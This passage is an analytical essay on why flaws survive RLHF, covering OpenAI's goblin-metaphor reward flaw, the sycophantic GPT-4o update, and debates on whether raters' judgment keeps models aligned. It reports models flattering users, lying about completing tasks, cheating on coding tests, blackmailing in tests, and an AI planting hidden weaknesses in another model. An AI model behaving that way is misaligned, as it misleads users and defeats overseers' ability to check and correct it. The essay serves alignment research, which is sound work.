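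The evidence suggests that the flaw came from the reward and that optimization and the reuse of outputs spread it. OpenAI does not explain how it made the Nerdy reward, so it is unclear whether the flaw entered at labeling or at reward modeling. If people or an AI judge had compared playful answers and preferred the ones with creature metaphors, the reward model would have learned their preference correctly, and the flaw would have entered at labeling.

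The audit also leaves some doubt about whether the reward favored the word itself, since outputs with goblins may have been more playful in other ways. Rewriting the answers to remove only the creature and scoring them again would settle this. The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, not the size of the advantage. The parallel increase without the prompt is good evidence that the habit transferred, but another reward that favored creatures on all prompts could also have caused it.

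OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Because it made all of these changes, we can't tell from the outcome which was necessary. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool Codex that hides the habit without removing it from the model. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction's opening: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". The instruction allows exceptions when a creature is clearly relevant.

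### Flaws that no single answer contains

OpenAI writes that one "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless, even charming. The flaw was how often it appeared across many answers, whereas raters and reward models judge one answer at a time.

Suppose a creature metaphor appears in 0.1% of the reference model's answers and raters prefer the answer with the creature 55% of the time. The metaphor's lead is only 0.20 points, but at $\beta=14$ its share of answers rises to 1.6%, about sixteen times the original rate. Someone who reads 50 answers has a 44% chance of seeing no creature. Fresh raters would approve each answer too, so the checks would assign the flaw to labeling even though no rater made a mistake.

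A rater would need to see many answers from the same model to notice such a habit, so counting takes less work. In the example, about 1,600 of 100,000 answers would mention a creature, compared with 100 before training. A developer could then subtract a small penalty from the scores of those answers, as Shapira and colleagues proposed for sycophancy. Here a penalty of 0.20 points would keep the share at 0.1%. But someone first has to think of counting goblins, as OpenAI's researcher did. Comparing the frequency of every word between successive models would avoid the need to guess which word to count, though it would miss habits that are not tied to particular words.

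### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had decided the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier model the next day.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company put too much weight on short-term feedback and did not consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and others involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened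 its primary reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how changes that are harmless by themselves can combine to cause a flaw. Suppose the primary reward puts a flattering answer one point below a plain one, the reference model flatters in 10% of answers, and $\beta=5$. Training then reduces flattery to 0.07%. Now suppose two changes each raise the flattering answer's score by 0.6 points. Either change alone brings flattery to only 1.5%, but together they put the flattering answer 0.2 points above the plain one and bring flattery to 23%.

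OpenAI's tests before the release did not show how bad the update was. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test (a comparison of two versions on live users) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for it. OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

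The two accounts suggest that the new reward's flaw arose at labeling, since users saw agreeable answers and sometimes rated them up. Consistent with this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Arena voters tended to prefer the more agreeable answer when a prompt contained an invalid moral claim. Weighting the rewards belongs to reward modeling, because the weights determined the score used in training. If the primary reward did count against sycophancy, as OpenAI believes, the flaw got through when the company combined that reward with the others.

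Neither account proves this. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It published no reward scores for flattering and plain answers, no plot of sycophancy over training and no result from a run without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. A run without that data would show whether the new reward was necessary for the flaw, and runs with each change alone would show whether any single change was enough to cause it.

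The A/B test was also a weak check on this reward because both relied on the immediate reactions of ChatGPT users. A preference that distorted the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data would have distorted the test in the same direction. To detect such an error, a developer needs judgments from people who do not share the preference, or from the same users after they have had more time with the model.

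## Which stages does the raters' advantage over the model cover?

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update within days because people who read its answers could tell that something was wrong. According to the evaluator-advantage account, this ability is why RLHF works on current models. Yet the update had already gone through training on human feedback. Whether the case supports the account or counts against it depends on what the account predicts.

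### What its proponents say

Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an essay adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, gives a recent version of this account. Hubinger writes that overseeing systems less smart than humans "should not be that hard", because a person can read a transcript and see whether it is problematic. Developers can use that judgment as ground truth and keep changing the training until the problem goes away. If the system is smarter than its overseers, their judgment becomes unreliable. Hubinger thinks current models are still safely below that point. People use AI to help them read long transcripts, but only because there is so much to read.

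Jan Leike bases a similar view on the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and that comparing two smartphones is much easier than building a better one. He also notes that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet reviewing committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. However, two committees that each accepted a quarter of all papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time.

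In January 2026, Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that developers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what their models produced.

The strong reading of these claims is that flaws people easily see should not survive training on people's judgments. A weaker reading is that such flaws may well survive, but developers can remove them once someone notices.

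Hubinger and Leike both defend the weak reading. Leike lists visible flaws in models from 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet often hacked test cases, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and Grok 4 called itself "MechaHitler". Early snapshots of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception, most of which Anthropic removed before release. Leike takes the improvement in later models as evidence that developers can manage such problems. The strong reading is still worth testing, because we should expect it to hold if the raters' advantage fully explains RLHF's success.

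### What good judgment achieves in one round of training

People's ability to judge outputs enters RLHF through the labels. A label counts against a flaw only if one of the two compared responses lacks the flaw and raters dislike the flaw more than they like whatever comes with it.

Raters can also miss flaws they are able to recognize. Leike describes an experiment in which people found 50% more flaws when a model wrote critiques to help them, although the model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for humans. Without help, they therefore missed at least a third of the flaws they could have recognized. Leike suggests that they may not have been very careful.

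Good judgment also can't help with an answer that nobody sees. One of Leike's own examples, the satisfiability problem, illustrates this limit. The task is to find true-or-false values for a list of variables that make a logical formula true. Anyone can quickly check a proposed set of values, though finding one may take a very long search. Most computer scientists believe there is no similarly quick way to confirm that no set of values works. Rating an answer is like checking one proposed set of values. Establishing that a model has no visible flaws would require showing that no prompt could provoke one.

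Suppose a flaw occurs in 20% of the reference model's responses, raters mislabel 1% of comparisons, and $\beta=1$. On the kinds of prompt that raters saw, the exact solution reduces the flaw's rate to 0.25%. If 10% of users' prompts are of kinds that raters never saw, and the reward model has learned nothing that applies to them, the rate stays at 20% on those prompts and is 2.2% overall. If raters made a tenth as many errors, the overall rate would fall only to 2.0%.

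Reward modeling also limits the raters' advantage. *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* points out that training can fail even with a perfect reward signal, because the policy trains on a learned approximation of that signal, which is wrong on some unfamiliar cases.

In the earlier worked example of the bound proved by Tang and colleagues, the labels contributed a typical error of 0.08 and imperfect fitting contributed 0.06. Flawless raters would remove only the 0.08, so the bound on the reward model's error in scoring the final policy would fall from 0.57 to about 0.34. The fitting error, the prompt mismatch and the drift in style would remain.

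The clearest evidence against the strong reading comes from experiments with perfectly consistent labels. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the evaluator was always right by construction, yet heavy optimization still made the policies worse. A better evaluator could not have prevented this.

### Rating and retraining repeatedly

Defenders of the account can reply that developers train a model more than once and can collect new labels on each new policy's outputs. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of doing this but did not test it.

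Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds. In each round, the current policy, a 410-million-parameter language model, wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled the pairs in place of human raters. A new reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters learned from the labels, and the policy then trained against it for 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

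The gap between the new reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, policies that moved beyond a KL divergence of about 200 fell to negative gold scores. By the fourth round, policies that started again from the reference model kept positive scores even at that distance. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked best. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four, whatever the researchers changed.

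The starting point of each round also mattered, and restarting from the reference model was the most reliable. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy could not recover from its earlier overoptimization, and its average gold score did not exceed zero in the third and fourth rounds. Mixing the old and new policies helped on average but did not fix the worst runs. Wolf and colleagues add that restarting limits how far a policy can improve, so a developer has to weigh avoiding old mistakes against improving further.

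Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about visible flaws. The gold model never mislabeled a pair, so the experiment does not test preferences that raters share, which repeated rounds make worse. The instructions came from the same collection in every round, so new rounds covered the policy's new responses but no new kinds of prompt.

### Low stakes

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, gives the theoretical argument for repetition in *Low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions and only about its average behavior over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain. Developers then don't have to anticipate difficult inputs, because they can train on the decisions that actually arise. If the inputs change, the system may behave badly until it adapts.

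To make this precise, let $U_t(y)$ be the expected value of the outcome if the AI gives output $y$ at step $t$ and behaves as an aligned model would at every later step. Write $y_t$ for the actual output and $y_t^*$ for the aligned model's output. The total loss from using the actual model for $T$ steps is

$$U_0(y_0^*)-U_T(y_T)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big[U_t(y_t^*)-U_t(y_t)\big].$$

The equation holds because giving the actual output now and behaving well afterward has the same value as making the aligned choice at the next step, so $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)=U_t(y_t)$ and the intermediate terms cancel. The total loss is therefore a sum of shortfalls on single decisions, and ordinary training can reduce those shortfalls.

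The low-stakes goal is a total loss of order $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, where $\rho$ is the largest loss one decision can cause and $k$ is the number of steps before developers can train on a decision. If each step is a month of use and developers retrain every month, meeting this goal would limit the loss over 25 months to $5\rho$, ignoring a constant factor. A model that never improved could lose $25\rho$. If developers can train on a decision only after three months, the limit rises to $15\rho$.

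A standard theorem guarantees this rate for training problems with a convex loss. Neural networks don't have a convex loss, but Christiano expects a similar result for them on heuristic grounds. His argument also assumes a perfect objective, a training signal that values every output correctly. In RLHF, that signal has to come from people's judgments. The argument therefore assumes the correct signal that the raters' advantage is supposed to provide, and it covers the shifts in inputs and outputs that the advantage doesn't cover.

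| Stage | One round with raters who judge well | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | No help with prompts and responses that nobody rated | Raters see the policy's new responses, and see new kinds of prompt if developers collect them |
| Labeling | Direct help if one response lacks the flaw and raters dislike it | The same help, but a flaw that raters like spreads further |
| Reward modeling | Cleaner labels, which the reward model can still misread | New labels on the cases that it misjudged |
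| Optimization | No limit on how far the policy drifts | A check after each stretch of optimization, with some overoptimization left |

Together, the two arguments cover every stage, but only if someone notices the flaw, single errors are tolerable, and the fix lasts.

Visible flaws meet the first condition more easily because users can notice them too. At roughly 4.3 billion messages a day, a flaw in one of every 100,000 ChatGPT answers would appear about 43,000 times daily. Raters who read 50,000 random answers would have a 61% chance of never seeing it. But users can also like a flaw, as they did with flattery, or see too few answers to recognize a habit. Mentions of goblins had spread widely in ChatGPT's metaphors before a researcher asked colleagues to count them.

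The second condition holds for goblins, since no single goblin does much harm. It holds less well for an agent that blackmails someone, because the first real case could cause damage that retraining can't undo. Christiano's definition excludes systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources from people. He also warns that even when stakes are low, things can go wrong in thousands of small steps, none disastrous by itself, if people can't understand what AI systems are doing.

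Evidence on the third condition is mixed. Leike reports that agentic misalignment stayed near zero in later Claude models, but the goblins reached a later model partly because OpenAI had reused earlier outputs as training examples. Retraining on raters' judgments can't remove a flaw that most raters prefer, so it seems premature for a commenter under Christiano's post to declare the low-stakes problem solved.

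### Why models behave well on inputs nobody rated

Models often behave well on inputs that raters never saw, and the raters' advantage cannot explain this by itself. Another explanation is that language models already know a lot about what people value before RLHF begins. In the same 2022 essay in which he defends evaluation, Leike writes that they come "preloaded" with this knowledge and are surprisingly easy to train to behave more nicely.

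InstructGPT is his main evidence. About 50,000 comparisons improved raters' opinion of it as much as making the model more than a hundred times larger. So few comparisons probably brought out abilities and values that the model had already learned from its training text, rather than teaching it good manners, useful formatting and basic ethics from scratch.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this into a theory in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during its first phase of training, when it learns to predict text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a few thousand comparisons that reward helpful, honest answers about cooking can also improve answers about tax law, because both come from the same character.

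Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a short companion piece, adds that human-like behavior seems to be the default and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that isn't human-like. But human-like behavior isn't always good. People flatter and bluff, and many AI characters in fiction turn on their makers. Kutasov and colleagues explained the blackmail as the model continuing a dramatic story. So the model's knowledge of people and fiction could explain both its good behavior on some unrated inputs and its visible flaws on others.

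Some evidence favors this explanation over one based only on the raters. The advice set that Kutasov and colleagues used reduced agents' misbehavior without showing any agent in a dilemma, so it can't have worked by covering such situations better. A change in the model's general character fits this result better.

The explanations are compatible. Raters may do the selecting, and it takes little skill to tell a polite, sensible character from a hostile one. But if most of the good behavior comes from what models learn before RLHF, its spread to unrated inputs is weak evidence that human judgment makes RLHF work. The good behavior would also depend on how intensively developers train the model. Hubinger thinks that relatively small amounts of reinforcement learning just bring out an existing character, and that long training on real-world goals would more likely produce a coherent agent with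 its own aims.

### Where evaluation is not easier

Leike lists several exceptions to the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. It is easier to write your own signature than to judge whether a squiggle is your signature. Buyers of nutritional supplements need expensive laboratory equipment to tell whether a product contains what its label lists, and bad products flood the market. An adversary can also deliberately make an output hard to check. In Leike's example, a malicious AI plants a hidden weakness in another model by manipulating the randomness in its training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it.

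Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, see the main danger in AI safety research itself, where some tasks have no clear criteria for success and human judgment of them is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what a set of safety tests implies about a more capable model. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful about empirical alignment research, because it looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, while other kinds may be especially hard to judge.

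These exceptions can't explain easily visible flaws, which are by definition easy to evaluate, but they change what we can conclude when visible flaws disappear. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training for human approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose 10% of a model's answers have an obvious error and 2% have a subtle one. Raters catch 95% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, and training removes the errors they catch. Afterward, 0.5% of answers have an obvious error and 1.6% have a subtle one. The model makes far fewer errors, but subtle ones now make up 76% of the total instead of 17%.

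Commenters on Hubinger's essay argued about how long people will keep their advantage over the model. Adrià Garriga-Alonso replied that alignment is easier than Hubinger thinks because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls. Garriga-Alonso added that each aligned model can help people supervise its slightly smarter successor, and cited "sandwiching" experiments as evidence. In these experiments, people without expert knowledge worked with an AI assistant and scored higher than the people or the assistant did alone.

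Others doubted that this result would carry over to stronger models. People and the AI models of 2022 were good at different things, so each could correct the other, but a person has nothing comparable to add once a model is better at every part of a task. A commenter who had done follow-up work reported that some participants in the exam-question part seemed to defer to the model mainly when they were unsure. In the part about long stories, people read more carefully than the model. One participant asked for the passage behind the model's answer and saw that it supported a different answer.

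Hubinger agreed that current methods are working but expects the problem to get harder, arguing that capabilities grow exponentially and so the gap between successive models widens. Another commenter, who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, objected that this depends on how capabilities are measured. The index rises roughly in a straight line, which means steady gaps between models. Hubinger pointed to the length of tasks that models can complete and to AI revenue, both of which grow exponentially, but conceded that revenue is tricky to translate into the difficulty of oversight. The dispute is hard to settle because none of these measures tracks how much of a model's work people can still check, which is what matters here.

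A critic attacked the essay from the opposite side. Hubinger had written that the choice between what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would want after ideal reflection would be close, and that he would probably choose Claude. The critic answered that the model had covered "not more than one millionth" of the distance to a human in this respect, because the character it plays need not share the preferences of the system that plays it. Hubinger replied that the essay's whole point was that good behavior now should not make us confident about the future. If the critic is right, a model may satisfy its raters with every answer and still have values they have never judged.

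### What a visible flaw is evidence of

An easily visible flaw in a finished model refutes the strong reading, which implies that the flaw should not be there. It can't show that people have lost their advantage over the model, because anyone who sees the flaw can judge it correctly.

It has much less bearing on the weak reading. If each release of a model brings ten new visible flaws, and developers remove half of all existing flaws before the next release, the number settles at about 20 per release, although the average flaw lasts only two releases. Users would always find something to complain about, even though developers can fix what people notice.

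Following flaws after someone has noticed them is a better test of the weak reading. The disappearance of blackmail from Anthropic's tests supports it. Cheating on programming tests supports it less. Leike mentions such cheating as a flaw of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. More than a year later, Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default on coding tasks that were impossible to solve. They also cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 lied about having completed such a task in 29% of samples.

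Impossible tasks provoke cheating, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models cheat in ordinary use. Rewards for programming also often come from automatic tests, and then no rater judges the cheating. The weak reading could still be true of flaws that developers show to raters. But even a developer who knows about a flaw and can recognize it may take more than a year to remove it.

Visible flaws also provide information about hidden ones. Gaps in sampling, errors in the reward model and excessive optimization can affect both kinds, but raters can penalize only the flaws they see. If both kinds are equally common in the reference model and equally well covered by the prompts, we should expect hidden flaws to survive at least as often as visible ones.
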